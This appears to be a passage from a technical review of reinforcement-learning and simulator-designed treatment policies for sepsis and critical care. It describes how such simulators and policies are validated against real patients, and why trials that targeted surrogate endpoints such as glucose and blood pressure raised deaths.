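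In An's 2004 simulations, no single drug or simple combination had worked, so Cockrell and An asked whether any treatment could control sepsis in the model. A treatment could raise or lower 12 immune signals, each at one of nine strengths, and change all the settings every 12 hours. Eight rounds allow about 10<sup>91</sup> different treatments. To search them, Cockrell and An used a genetic algorithm, which starts with a set of candidates, keeps the better ones, combines their settings into new candidates, and repeats. One search could take a million hours of processor time and cost about $100,000.

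The algorithm trained on one virtual patient, using ten random futures that began 12 hours after the injury. Its score was the sum of tissue damage and remaining infection 12 hours after the last round began. Cockrell and An then ran each winning treatment until the patients recovered or died.

| Best treatment found with 12-hour rounds | Deaths, training patient | Deaths, patients with the same five settings |
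|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 82% |
| One 12-hour round | 87% | 95% |
| Two rounds | 71% | 75% |
| Five rounds | 30% | 44% |
| Eight rounds | 12% | 16% |

A single round of three or six hours lowered the death rate by only two to four points. The 12-hour round that the algorithm rated best led to more deaths than no treatment, even though the algorithm could have left every signal alone. It probably chose that round because damage and infection were lower at the time of scoring and the harm came later. Longer runs exposed this flaw because it was in the scoring rule, but they would not have exposed a flaw in the rules for the cells, since they use the same rules.

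The team also tried the eight-round treatment on 8,291 other parameter sets. Death rates fell overall, but the sickest groups split into patients who responded and patients who did not. One patient who did not respond was unusually sensitive to a signal that increases the number of neutrophils. By the third round this patient had too many neutrophils, and the remaining rounds, designed for an average response, made the inflammation worse. When the team paused the simulation and searched again from that point, five new rounds cut the patient's risk of death from 75% to 8%. Because real patients can't be paused, the group's next step was a policy that adjusts during treatment. Cockrell and An also warned that a strategy found this way is "only as valid as the model upon which it was trained".

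### A policy that reacts to the patient

Petersen, Yang and colleagues (2018) used RL to train a policy that reads the patient's state and resets all 12 signals at every step, in *Precision medicine as a control problem*. One neural network proposes the doses and another estimates their long-run score. Training then shifts the first network towards doses that the second scores higher. The policy gained 250 points if the patient recovered and lost 250 if the patient died, with small rewards along the way for reducing tissue damage. A small penalty for drug use stood in for side effects, which the simulator does not model. The size of the penalty was chosen to suit the training and was not based on the toxicity of any real drug.

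The team trained the policy on 3,500 simulated illnesses, all with the same five parameters for the injury and the patient's resilience. The policy first learned to keep patients alive without curing them, and later learned to cure them. Of these patients, 46% died without treatment and none died under the finished policy. Across 500 other parameter sets, the policy reduced the death rate from 46.0% to 0.8% and did not increase it in any set.

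This result is less surprising than it looks because none of the five settings changes how a signal acts on a cell. A policy that has learned the model's rules from one group of simulated patients can therefore use them in all the others, but a real patient's cells might follow different rules.

The policy also had information that no hospital has, since its 21 readings included the total infection and total tissue damage in the body. According to *A design specification for Critical Illness Digital Twins (CIDTs) to cure sepsis* (An and Cockrell, 2024), it received new readings every six minutes. Petersen and colleagues presented the work as a test of whether such control is possible at all, and planned to look next for policies that need fewer measurements and use existing drugs.

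A later study, *AI discovery of multi-modal immunomodulatory control of sepsis* (Cockrell, Larie and An), simulated infections that no antibiotic could treat. Its policy reduced the death rate from 85% to 12% in training. In 1,190 other parameter sets with untreated death rates of 75% to 85%, the policy reduced the death rate to 7.3%. This slightly better result on patients it had not trained on suggests that the two groups were very similar.

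### Existing drugs, every six hours

*Preparing for the next pandemic* used a setup closer to clinical practice. Its policy could change only six signals, for which the paper says approved drugs exist, and only every six hours. The policy based its decisions on blood levels of 11 immune signals and related molecules, without measurements of infection or damage. The simulated patients still received no antibiotics.

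In the training group, 90% of treated patients recovered, compared with 61% without treatment. The researchers then tested the policy on four other groups, with different bacteria, infection sizes and patient resilience. Recovery in these groups rose from 16–37% without treatment to 52–83% with it. "Recovered" includes some patients who had not fully healed by day 21 but whose damage was low enough that it always heals in the model.

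| Study | What the policy reads | Signals it changes | How often | Deaths in training, without and with treatment | Deaths in other parameter sets, without and with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockrell and An | Nothing; the sequence is fixed | 12 | Every 12 hours | 68%, 12% | Not given as one figure |
| Petersen and colleagues | 21 totals, including tissue damage | 12 | Every 6 minutes | 46%, 0% | 46.0%, 0.8% |
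| Cockrell and colleagues | All signals in the model | Up to 11 | Every 6 minutes | 85%, 12% | 75–85%, 7.3% |
| *Preparing for the next pandemic* | 11 blood levels | 6 | Every 6 hours | 39%, 10% (not recovered) | 63–84%, 17–48% (not recovered) |

The last policy did much worse than the earlier ones outside its training group, and it still relied on unrealistic assumptions. It needs blood tests that the paper acknowledges do not yet exist. Each simulated drug acts for exactly six hours and can cut a signal to a thousandth of its level. Many real drugs of this type are antibodies that stay in the blood far longer. About half a dose of infliximab, which blocks TNF, remains after a week, so a doctor could not use it to alternate between raising and lowering TNF as the policy did. The policy also raised IL-4 and IL-12 almost all the time, whereas the approved drugs that act on these two signals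 block them.

The policy succeeded partly because the simulated drugs are easier to control than real ones. Testing it on the four groups could not show this because the drugs worked the same way in all of them.

### The Critical Illness Digital Twin

An and Cockrell's 2024 paper combines this work into a design for a digital twin. Repeated blood tests would keep a simulated copy of the patient up to date, and an RL policy trained in the simulator would set the drugs. The paper repeats the 2022 policy results.

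An and Cockrell add a way to handle uncertainty about the model's rules. They put the rules in a table with 25 rows, one for each rule, and 17 columns, one for each signal. Most entries start at zero, meaning the modellers included no link between that signal and that rule. A search algorithm then fills in possible links and keeps every version of the table that is consistent with patient data. One dataset came from 199 trauma patients, 92 of whom had developed severe lung failure. A version counts as consistent if at least one of its 100 random runs reaches a measured value. This loose standard is useful for a safety test because it keeps many different versions in which the policy might fail.

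But the paper does not report such a test. Its four test groups vary the patient, the bacteria and the size of the infection but keep the same rules. An and Cockrell hope training on the whole range of possible rules will make the policy more robust. They say they cannot yet confirm that the simulator represents reality well enough, and they call the design a theoretical solution.

The next proposed step is to test the complete system in living animals. The animals would need the same life support as intensive-care patients, because sepsis often develops in people who would have died without life support, and their bodies reach states that untreated animals never do. The animals would also have to vary as much as patients do, whereas laboratory experiments usually keep them as similar as possible. Blood tests also may not show enough of what is happening inside the organs.

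*BDT Project*, a set of slides from September 2024 (An, 2024), still listed testing in large animals as an area for development. No group appears to have published an animal test of any of these policies by December 2026. So far, the only evidence that they would save lives comes from the simulator that produced them.

### How small errors add up

A simulator can be nearly right at each step and still be far off about who survives. A standard argument limits this error. Let *e* be the largest total variation distance between the simulator's predicted distribution for the next step and the real distribution. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If *e* is 0.01 and the simulator gives a 30% chance that a patient's blood pressure will fall below 65 mmHg in the next four hours, the real chance is between 29% and 31%.

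Now imagine a real patient and a virtual copy who start in the same state and follow the same policy. If the distance is at most *e*, we can match up their chance events so that they end the first step in different states with a probability of at most *e*. While they remain in the same state, the policy gives them the same doses, and the argument applies again at the next step. The probability that they separate at some point in *H* steps is therefore at most

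$$1-(1-e)^H\le He$$

If the real and simulated patients never separate, they either both live or both die. The real and simulated probabilities of death can therefore differ by at most *H* times *e*. The argument requires the bound *e* to hold in every state the patient reaches, whatever happened before.

Three days of treatment in four-hour steps is 18 steps. With *e* = 0.01, the limit is 18 percentage points, or 16.5 using the more exact expression on the left. Suppose 40% of patients die under usual care and the simulator predicts 30% under a new policy. The real death rate under the new policy could be from 12% to 48%, so the simulation can't rule out that the policy is worse than usual care.

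An error as small as 0.01 is also hard to verify. A team needs roughly 6,000 observations of patients in the same state on the same dose to measure a probability of about 20% to within one percentage point. The AI Clinician's 17,083 patients provided about 220,000 four-hour blocks for 18,800 pairs of state and dose, an average of about 12 observations per pair.

Eighteen points is the worst case, as an exact formula for the error shows:

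$$\hat D-D=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat T(s'\mid s_t,a_t)-T(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\,\hat r_t(s')\Big]$$

Here *D* is the real probability of death and *D̂* is the simulated one. *T* and *T̂* are the real and simulated probabilities of moving to each next state, and *r̂*<sub>t</sub>(*s′*) is the simulated risk of dying from state *s′* onwards. The average is over the states real patients would pass through and the doses they would receive under the policy.

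To reach the full 18 points, the simulator would have to move one patient in 100 from certain death to certain survival at every step. Most errors move patients between states with more similar risks. If the risks differ by 20 points, 18 such errors add up to 3.6 points. Errors in opposite directions also cancel.

The simulator's errors are less likely to cancel when the policy has been optimised in it. At each step the policy chooses the dose with the lowest simulated risk, so it favours doses for which the simulator puts too many patients into safe states. Suppose the simulated risk of death is wrong by one percentage point at each step. If the direction of the error is random, as it might be for a doctor who never saw the simulator, the total error after 18 steps is typically about four points. If the simulator underestimates the risk of the policy's chosen dose at every step, the total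 is 18 points. The policy may also lead patients into states for which the modellers had few data, where the error per step, *e*, is larger than 0.01.

### Testing outside the training simulator

The most direct remedy is to test the policy in a simulator that was not used to train it. If the predicted benefit shrinks a lot, the policy was probably exploiting errors in the training simulator. Böttcher, Fonseca and Laubenbacher (2024), in *Control of Medical Digital Twins with Artificial Neural Networks*, ran a similar experiment on a simulated population of predators and prey, aiming for 10% more prey and 50% fewer predators by removing some of each. They compared a controller trained directly on the full simulation with controls calculated from simpler equations fitted to it. When they applied both to the full simulation, the controls from the equations were further from the best solution.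 In this experiment, the full simulation stood in for reality, and the equations stood in for a simulator that only approximates it.

The simulators used for training and testing need different data and a different structure, and preferably different authors. BioGears and Pulse would be a poor pair because they were developed from the same code. A later version of the training simulator is not independent either. In the EHR-MPC study, for example, both versions had learned from the same records. Even simulators built by separate teams can share a mistake if both teams relied on the same mouse experiments.

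There may also be no suitable second simulator. The policy in *Preparing for the next pandemic* needs 11 blood levels every six hours, and the four-equation model of Reynolds and colleagues includes none of them. Teams working on blood pressure have more choice and could, for example, train a vasopressor policy in a learned simulator and test it in a circulation model.

The policy may fail in the second simulator because that simulator is wrong, so the team has to find out why the policy failed before rejecting it. A team that keeps revising the policy until it passes has in effect trained it on both simulators and needs a third for the final test.

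Another remedy is to vary the simulator's parameters at random, during training or testing, so that a policy does badly if it depends on one exact value. *An In-Silico Study on the Design of Biological Controllers for Sepsis Regulation* varied six parameters between half and twice their normal values. One simulated controller succeeded in 85% of cases to begin with, and in more when one type of immune cell turned into another faster. Like a sensitivity analysis, such results show which parameters to measure first.

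Varying a simulator's parameters doesn't add anything that its equations leave out. If drugs stop working after six hours in every version of the simulator, varying other parameters won't show what happens when the effects last for a week. The team would have to make the duration a parameter. It also has to choose a range for each parameter. If the ranges are too narrow, the test is easy, and if they are very wide, the policy may become so cautious that it barely treats anyone.

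A team can also train the policy in several simulators at once and penalize doses on which the simulators disagree. A simple score for each dose is the average predicted survival minus the standard deviation of the predictions. The predictions below are invented.

| | Five simulators' predicted survival | Average | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dose | 70%, 71%, 69%, 70%, 70% | 70 | 0.6 | 69.4 |
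| Unusual dose | 95%, 60%, 88%, 52%, 85% | 76 | 16.8 | 59.2 |

A penalty for disagreement between the simulators would make the policy choose the familiar dose instead of the unusual one. This works if the simulators are wrong in different ways. Five neural networks trained on the same hospital records could all wrongly learn that norepinephrine lowers the chance of reaching a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, and because they would agree closely, the penalty would be almost zero. The size of the penalty is also a matter of judgement, since doubling it makes the policy safer if the unusual dose is bad but deprives patients of a better treatment if it is good.

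The last remedy is to restrict the policy to doses that doctors have given, as Komorowski did by deleting rare pairs of state and dose from the AI Clinician's table. This removes the options with the least evidence, but pairs that occurred only six times remained, and their outcomes may still be confounded.

A sequence of doses can also be new even when each dose is common. If half of all doctors would have agreed with the policy at each of 18 steps, only about one patient in 262,000 would have received the entire sequence. The records could then fail to show a cumulative harm, such as kidney damage from several days of slightly too much vasopressor.

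The restriction is hardly usable for immune drugs. Doctors don't adjust six immune signals every six hours in patients with sepsis, so a rule that allowed only familiar treatment would forbid the policy. A team with such a policy has to rely on the other remedies and on animal experiments.

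## Checking the simulator against real patients

A second simulator can expose a policy that exploits errors in the first, but the team still needs to validate its simulators against real patient data. Teams use "validation" for comparisons of very different strength, from drawing a curve through the same readings used to set the parameters to predicting the result of a clinical trial before it began.

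### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What the team compares | Errors that can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Simulated curves with the records used to set the parameters | Almost any, if the model has enough adjustable parameters |
| Forecast of the next hours | Predictions with later readings, under the treatment doctors chose | A wrong drug effect |
| Response to a changed treatment | Predicted and measured change after a new dose | Errors at other doses or over several days |
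| A different protocol in an independent group | Simulated results with those of patients whose records did not go into the virtual patients | Errors that the protocol itself corrects, and tuning to known results |
| A prediction registered before a trial | A dated forecast with the trial's later results | Errors in outcomes that the forecast left out |

A circulation model can closely fit almost any blood-pressure record if its vascular resistance can change every hour. When a patient's pressure drops from 70 to 55 mmHg because the heart is failing, the model will match the drop by widening the vessels. A policy that gives a vasopressor will then do well on that virtual patient, although the real heart might not have been able to pump against the higher resistance.

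Forecasting is a harder test because the model isn't given the later readings. But most patients change little in an hour, so a forecast of "no change" scores well, and the team should report how much better its simulator does. Good forecasts are also weak evidence that a simulator has a drug's effect right. The TWICE record model predicted clinical events as well as specialised models did, yet it wrongly predicted that norepinephrine would make low blood pressure less likely to recover.

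To check the simulator's response to treatment, the team needs data from moments when the dose changed, preferably for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition. Animal experiments provide such data because the researchers set the dosing schedule. In one study covered by Parvinian and colleagues, researchers used the first part of an experiment in which pigs received phenylephrine, a vasopressor, to set their model's parameters, then predicted the rest. They showed results for at least one animal, but they had also used that animal's data to develop the model.

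Comparing the simulator with results from an independent group of subjects treated under a different protocol tests the whole course of treatment, including how each dose affects the next reading and therefore the next dose. Hahn's group, for example, simulated a closed-loop fluid controller and then compared the simulation with the controller's results in 11 other pigs.

The strongest check is a forecast that the team cannot adjust afterwards. Before the trial enrols any patients, the team deposits the simulator, the virtual patients, the protocol and the predicted results with their margins of error. The margins must be narrow enough that the forecast could prove wrong. A prediction that between 20% and 40% of patients will die would be correct for most trials of septic shock.

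In *Next-generation, personalised, model-based critical care medicine*, Chase, Preiser and colleagues (2018) propose a similar but shorter list of three tests: prediction for individual patients, comparison of a protocol's simulated results with its results in clinical use, and cross-validation, in which virtual patients made from one group receive the protocol of another, similar group. They consider cross-validation the most rigorous. It is the best test of whether virtual patients respond correctly to a treatment their real counterparts did not get. But a registered forecast ranks above it here because the modellers may already know the other group's results.

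### Virtual trials of blood-glucose control

Critically ill patients often have high blood glucose even if they do not have diabetes, because stress hormones make the liver release more glucose and weaken the body's response to insulin. Staff infuse insulin to lower blood glucose, but too much insulin can make it dangerously low. As in blood-pressure control, staff keep adjusting the dose of a drug to hold one measurement within a target range.

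Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control*, carried out one of the most thorough checks of any critical-care simulator. Their model has three equations:

$$\frac{dG}{dt}=-p_GG-S_I(t)\,G\,\frac{Q}{1+\alpha_GQ}+\frac{P(t)+EGP_{max}-CNS}{V_G}$$

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=-kQ+kI$$

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=-\frac{nI}{1+\alpha_II}+\frac{u_{ex}(t)}{V_I}+e^{-k_Iu_{ex}(t)}I_B$$

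*G* is blood glucose, *I* is insulin in the blood and *Q* is insulin acting in the tissues. In the first equation, glucose falls at a rate that depends partly on insulin. Feeding (*P*) and the liver (*EGP*<sub>max</sub>) add glucose, and the brain uses some (*CNS*). In the second, insulin acts with a delay. In the third, the body clears insulin from the blood, while the infusion (*u*<sub>ex</sub>) and the pancreas (*I*<sub>B</sub>) add more. The pancreas makes less as the infusion increases. *V*<sub>G</sub> and *V*<sub>I</sub> are volumes, and the remaining letters are constants.

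The important quantity is insulin sensitivity, *S*<sub>I</sub>, which sets how strongly a given amount of insulin lowers glucose. The fitting procedure gives each patient a new value every hour and uses the same constants for everyone. A virtual patient is therefore a real patient's hourly series of sensitivities, together with the feeding that patient received. To test a new protocol, the simulator replays the series with different insulin doses. *Improving glycemic control in critically ill patients* calls this a clone, as distinct from a generic virtual patient, which can predict only group results.

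The replay relies on the assumption that the patient's sensitivity would have been the same with different doses of insulin, which can be false even if the model fits the record perfectly. Suppose the model is set up with the patient's pancreas supplying one unit of insulin an hour, but it really supplies two, and staff infuse one more. If the three units together remove 30 mg of glucose a minute, each unit removes 10. With only two units in the model, the fitted value is 15 per unit, and the model still reproduces the record exactly. If a new protocol infuses four units an hour, the model predicts a removal of 15 × 5 = 75 mg a minute, when the real figure would be 10 × 6 = 60 (ignoring the effect of the infusion on the pancreas). The simulator overstates the insulin effect by 25%, and no check under the original treatment could have shown the error.

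#### The patients and the first two checks

The data came from the Belgian pilot centre of Glucontrol, a randomised trial of two insulin protocols. The target blood glucose was 4.4 to 6.1 mmol/L under the intensive protocol and 7.8 to 10.0 under the conventional one. Under both, nurses adjusted the insulin infusion according to glucose readings. Under the intensive protocol, for example, they raised the infusion by 1 unit an hour if the reading was between 7.8 and 10.0, and stopped it if the reading was below 4.4.

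Chase and colleagues kept 211 of the 350 Belgian patients, with 7,391 glucose readings over 29,777 hours. They excluded anyone who had received no insulin, had fewer than five readings, or had little or no recorded feeding for more than 48 hours. The model had been developed with data from patients in Christchurch, New Zealand, not from the Belgian patients.

The median error of the fit was below 0.25%. This is weak evidence, because the procedure could choose a new sensitivity every hour but had only about one glucose reading every four hours to fit.

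To forecast glucose an hour ahead, the team held each patient's latest insulin sensitivity constant and entered the insulin and feeding that the patient actually received. The median error was 3.5% overall, 4.3% in the intensive group and 2.8% in the conventional group. Glucose sensors have errors of 7% to 12%, so the forecast was about as good as the measurements allow. Where readings were two hours apart, however, the team compared the forecast with a straight line drawn between them. Forecasts over two to four hours had larger errors because sensitivity changes more in that time.

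#### Swapping the protocols

For the harder checks, the team ran each protocol on virtual patients from its own group and then on those from the other group. The first comparison tests whether the simulator can reproduce the trial it came from, and the second is the cross-validation. The insulin, feeding and glucose figures below are medians across patients, and the last column gives each group's overall rate of readings per patient per day.

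| | Insulin (units/h) | Glucose from feeding (g/h) | Blood glucose (mmol/L) | Readings per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intensive protocol** | | | | |
| Real patients (142) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Their virtual copies, readings at the real times | 1.8 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Their virtual copies, all required readings | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.5 |
| Virtual patients from the conventional group (69) | 4.5 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
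| **Conventional protocol** | | | | |
| Real patients (69) | 0.6 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Their virtual copies, readings at the real times | 0.5 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Their virtual copies, all required readings | 0.6 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Virtual patients from the intensive group (142) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |

Chase and colleagues report that the simulated results were within 1% to 10% of the clinical data. That is true of blood glucose but not always of insulin. In the cross-validation of the intensive protocol, simulated and real patients had almost the same glucose (6.5 and 6.4 mmol/L), but the simulated patients received more than three times as much insulin (4.5 against 1.4 units an hour).

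The team gives two reasons for the difference. The virtual patients from the conventional group received the same feeding as their real counterparts, which contained 2.6 times as much glucose, so they needed more insulin. The simulated nurses also took every reading the protocol required, about twice as many as the real nurses had taken. Because the protocol adds insulin after each high reading, more readings lead to higher doses. After allowing for the extra readings, the team estimates that the simulated patients needed about 2.4 times as much insulin, close to the 2.6-fold difference in glucose.

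This explanation is plausible, and the other protocol supports it. When the conventional protocol treated virtual patients from the intensive group, who had been fed less, it used less insulin than the real patients received (0.2 against 0.6). But the correction is a ratio of medians calculated after the result was known, and it assumes that insulin needs rise in proportion to feeding. If the simulator had the strength of insulin wrong by a quarter, this comparison would probably not have shown it.

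The close match in glucose is weaker evidence than it looks, because both protocols adjust the insulin dose in response to glucose readings. If insulin worked only half as well in the simulator as in reality, glucose would stay high at first, but the protocol would keep adding insulin, and after a few more readings the virtual patients would reach the target on about twice the dose. The median glucose would hardly change. The error would appear in the insulin dose, which did not match.

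A policy that raises norepinephrine until blood pressure reaches 65 mmHg will produce pressures near 65 in most simulators, even when the simulated drug effect is badly wrong. A reviewer should therefore compare the simulated doses with the doses real patients needed, and look at how far the pressure fell before the policy corrected it.

The cleanest comparison of doses in the glucose study is between the real intensive group and virtual copies of the same patients, with readings at the same times. Feeding was also the same, but the virtual patients received 1.8 units of insulin an hour, compared with 1.4 for the real patients. Either the nurses gave less insulin than the protocol required or the model was wrong, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

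The exclusions also made the two randomised groups less alike. They removed 33 of 175 patients from the intensive group but 106 of 175 from the conventional group, mainly because the conventional group's higher glucose target left many patients with no insulin or few readings. The remaining patients in the two groups had similar severity scores, weights and starting glucose, and their insulin sensitivity varied from hour to hour by similar amounts. But the intensive group averaged 119 hours of data per patient and the conventional group 188, so the exclusions probably left a larger share of long-stay patients in the conventional group.

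Neither comparison includes the number of patients whose glucose fell dangerously low, the main hazard of insulin. A simulator can match the median glucose and still be wrong about the lowest 1% of readings.

#### Later tests of the method

The same modelling group had earlier used simulation to design SPRINT, an insulin protocol for the intensive care unit in Christchurch. The clinical results were very close to the simulated ones, so this was close to a successful forecast. But the simulator used records from patients at the same hospital, so the result could not show whether the method works elsewhere.

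Dickson, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisability of a Virtual Trials Method for Glycaemic Control in Intensive Care*, simulated virtual patients from units in New Zealand, Hungary and Belgium under their own unit's protocol and under the other units' protocols. The results were similar overall, but the first 24 to 48 hours could differ because patients in the three units started with different glucose levels and insulin sensitivities. That weakness matters for a safety test because staff are still finding out how a patient responds to insulin during those hours.

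Geoffrey Chase was an author of all these studies, so the modellers were not independent, although the patients were. In a 2018 review, his group knew of only two cross-validations of whole groups of patients and two comparisons of a simulated protocol with its clinical use. The review describes models of the circulation as only just reaching the first of its three levels of validation, which is prediction for individual patients.

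Glucose control is also an easier case than blood pressure control. Insulin has one main effect on one measurement, and a single number, insulin sensitivity, describes most of the differences between patients. A vasopressor acts on both the vessels and the heart, and blood pressure alone does not show which of them has changed. A method validated for glucose may therefore not work as well for blood pressure.

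### The record of circulation models

Few published models of the circulation have been through checks like these. Mulder, Warnaar and colleagues screened 10,704 articles for their April 2026 review, *Computational physiological models for hemodynamic management in critical care*, and found 183 on compartment models that could be useful in critical care.

| Finding | Share of the 183 articles |
|---|---|
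| Fitted parameters to individual patients | 25% |
| Presented some validation | 66% |
| Reached a moderate credibility score | 21% |
| Reported the model's characteristics adequately | 0% |
| Were still at the stage of prototype or development | 75% |
| Reached clinical testing | 4 articles (2%) |

Mulder and colleagues scored credibility against a risk-based framework, so a low score means that the article gave too little evidence for the model's proposed use. It does not prove that the model is wrong. Poor reporting also makes models harder to reuse, because a team that does not know a model's assumptions or how its software was checked has to repeat much of the work. The 25% is also a concern because a model that nobody has fitted to an individual patient cannot forecast that patient's next hours.

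Parvinian and colleagues' 2019 review of models used to test automatic critical-care devices found that many teams changed an existing model but rarely checked the new version. For example, several groups used the Slate model of how blood pressure responds to sodium nitroprusside, a drug that lowers it by widening the vessels. They varied the model's parameters to represent patients who were more or less sensitive to the drug, then tested their controllers on these simulated patients, usually without evidence that the model's output was still physiologically realistic over the wider range of parameters.

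Validation applies only to the version of a model that was tested and the range of conditions it was tested over. If a team checks a model only at normal drug sensitivity and then doubles that sensitivity, the old results give little support for the new simulated patients. The team often needs the simulator most for these patients, because a controller is more likely to fail in someone who responds unusually.

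Other teams cited a model's good fit to the data used to build it as evidence that the model was right. Those data were sometimes very limited. One model of the response to norepinephrine used three experiments, and the team showed that it agreed with data from a single animal. A model of breathing took its parameters from one healthy person. One team compared the behaviour of its model of newborn babies' circulation and breathing with physiology textbooks.

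Parvinian and colleagues found no clear link between what a model was for and how thoroughly its developers had checked it, although V&V 40 calls for one. Researchers often used the same model to design a controller and to test it. The simplifications that make a controller easy to design, such as treating the drug's effect as linear, also hide the conditions in which it might fail. In most of the studies, researchers examined whether they could design a controller with the model, but seldom whether the model was good enough for the purpose.

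A buyer can ask for the date and version of the model that was validated, and for a list of every change since then. Plotting the doses and blood pressures from the validation data and the simulated trial on the same chart also helps. If the policy often gives 0.5 micrograms of norepinephrine per kg per minute and the validation data went no higher than 0.2, the chart will show that the results depend on untested simulator behaviour.

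### A better measurement and more deaths

A simulator that predicts blood glucose or blood pressure perfectly may still miss the harm a treatment does, because these are surrogate endpoints. Two large trials show how serious this problem can be.

#### Tight glucose control

Before the NICE-SUGAR trial, there was good reason to expect tight glucose control to help, because patients with high glucose die more often and an earlier trial had found that intensive insulin treatment lowered deaths in intensive care. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009) reports the results of NICE-SUGAR, which randomised 6,104 patients to a glucose target of 4.5 to 6.0 mmol/L or one of 10.0 mmol/L or less.

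| | Tight control | Conventional control |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 90 days | 27.5% | 24.9% |
| Severe low glucose (2.2 mmol/L or less) | 6.8% | 0.5% |

The tight glucose target caused about one extra death for every 38 patients. That target was almost the same as the intensive target that Chase and colleagues simulated. Their simulator matched the median glucose under the intensive target to within 0.2 mmol/L, and a policy that kept virtual patients in the target range would have passed any test based on time in that range. The model has no variable for death, so it could not have shown the extra deaths.

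The simulator could have counted episodes of low glucose, which might explain some of the deaths. Severe low glucose affected 6.3 more patients in every 100 under tight control, and 2.6 more in every 100 died. If severe low glucose caused all the extra deaths, it must have killed about two in five of the additional patients affected, which seems high. Milder episodes may also have contributed, as may other effects of insulin or of the lower target.

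Chase and his colleagues argue in a 2018 review that the large trials failed in significant part because their fixed protocols did not manage the differences between patients. If they are right, a protocol designed in a simulator might reach the same target with fewer low readings and without the extra deaths. The argument is reasonable, but only a trial with deaths as its endpoint can settle it. A simulation can show that a new protocol causes fewer low readings, but not that a target of 6 mmol/L is safe even without them.

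#### A drug that raised blood pressure

Nitric oxide widens the blood vessels in septic shock and is one of the quantities in Clermont's model. The drug 546C88 blocks the enzyme that makes it, so it should raise blood pressure and reduce the need for norepinephrine. In an early trial with 312 patients it did both, but cardiac output and oxygen delivery fell.

The larger trial that followed enrolled 797 patients with septic shock at 124 intensive care units. Staff adjusted the dose of 546C88 to hold mean arterial pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg while trying to withdraw other vasopressors. According to the trial's report in *Critical Care Medicine* (2004), 59% of patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 49% on placebo. The independent safety board stopped the trial early. Patients on the drug had more heart failure, lower cardiac output and higher pressure in the lung vessels,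 and more died of cardiovascular causes.

546C88 would probably have passed a simulated trial whose only endpoint was time below 65 mmHg. The drug lowered cardiac output by the same mechanism as in the invented patient with the weak heart, whose blood pressure barely rose while blood flow dropped. It might therefore have failed a trial that used a circulation model with a realistic heart and set a written limit on the fall in output. The rise in lung pressure would have appeared only if the model also included the drug's effect on the lung vessels, which a team interested in blood pressure could easily have left out.

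#### Higher pressure targets

Harm also occurred with standard vasopressors. Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients*, randomised 518 patients aged 65 or over with septic shock to a target of 80 to 85 mmHg or one of 65 to 70. Staff kept pressure clearly higher in the higher-target group for most of the three days. Within 90 days, 39.3% of that group had died, compared with 28.6% of the lower-target group. The trial stopped early because of these results, which tends to exaggerate differences, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.6 to 18.9 percentage points.

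The known side effects do not explain the extra deaths. Patients with the higher target received about 60% more norepinephrine and nearly three times as much vasopressin, another vasopressor. They had slightly more disturbances of heart rhythm (13.2% against 11.2%), more events in which tissue lost its blood supply (9.0% against 5.4%) and more serious bleeding (5.5% against 3.1%), but each difference could be due to chance. Doctors attributed most of the extra deaths to the sepsis itself. A simulator that included every known side effect would probably still have underestimated the deaths.

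An earlier large trial, SEPSIS-PAM, compared the same two blood pressure targets in septic shock and found no difference in mortality, according to *Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial pressure* (2025), a later analysis of its data. The two trials' results may differ because their patients differed, or partly by chance. Neither result fits a rule that higher pressure saves lives.

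To predict survival from simulated blood pressure, a team may use hospital records to estimate how the risk of death rises with each hour below 65 mmHg. In those records, patients with low pressure die more often, partly because the most severe sepsis causes both the low pressure and the death. A vasopressor can raise the pressure without curing the sepsis, so a simulator that uses this estimate will overestimate how many patients a policy saves by raising their blood pressure.

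A team that reports simulated survival should check its simulator's link between blood pressure and death against trials that changed blood pressure. It can simulate the two pressure targets compared in SEPSIS-PAM, the two compared in the trial by Endo and colleagues, and treatment with 546C88, then compare the predicted change in deaths with the real one. If the simulator predicts fewer deaths in all three, its survival figures for a new policy are unreliable. A team whose simulator has no such link, or has one that fails this check, can still report blood pressure, cardiac output and doses, as long as it does not present them as lives saved.

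### False readings, delays and staff

Other harms arise between the patient and the policy, where many simulators assume that everything works perfectly.

A policy acts on the monitor's reading, which is sometimes wrong. An arterial line measures blood pressure through a fluid-filled tube, so if the sensor sits 10 cm above the heart, the reading is about 7 mmHg too low. A patient at 68 mmHg then appears to be at 61, and the policy raises the dose. Many simulations add small random errors to each reading, but these tend to cancel out over an hour, whereas a misplaced sensor gives the same error until someone moves it. The test should include such lasting errors, as well as brief false readings when the patient moves or a nurse flushes the line.

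For these tests, realistic errors may matter more than a realistic patient. Parvinian and colleagues point out that a simple patient model may be enough to test how a controller handles disturbances, if the disturbances resemble real ones. A team could record real monitor signals, including their faults, and feed them to the policy.

Delays can make a sensible policy overshoot. Suppose a policy checks blood pressure every five minutes and adds 0.05 micrograms of norepinephrine per kg per minute whenever it is below 65 mmHg, and the patient needs 0.10 to reach that pressure. If the patient responds immediately, the policy stops at 0.10. If each change takes 20 minutes to show on the monitor, because the drug has to travel through the tubing and act, the dose will have reached 0.25 by the time the effect of 0.10 appears. A simulator that leaves out the delay would show no overshoot.

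Leaving out a delay can also distort the rest of the model. Parvinian and colleagues describe a study that fitted two versions of a model of exhaled carbon dioxide to clinical data. The version with a transport delay predicted better, and the other fitted the data only when some of its parameters took values that no real body could have. A team that finds an implausible parameter value should check whether the equations are missing something before it adjusts the parameter's range.

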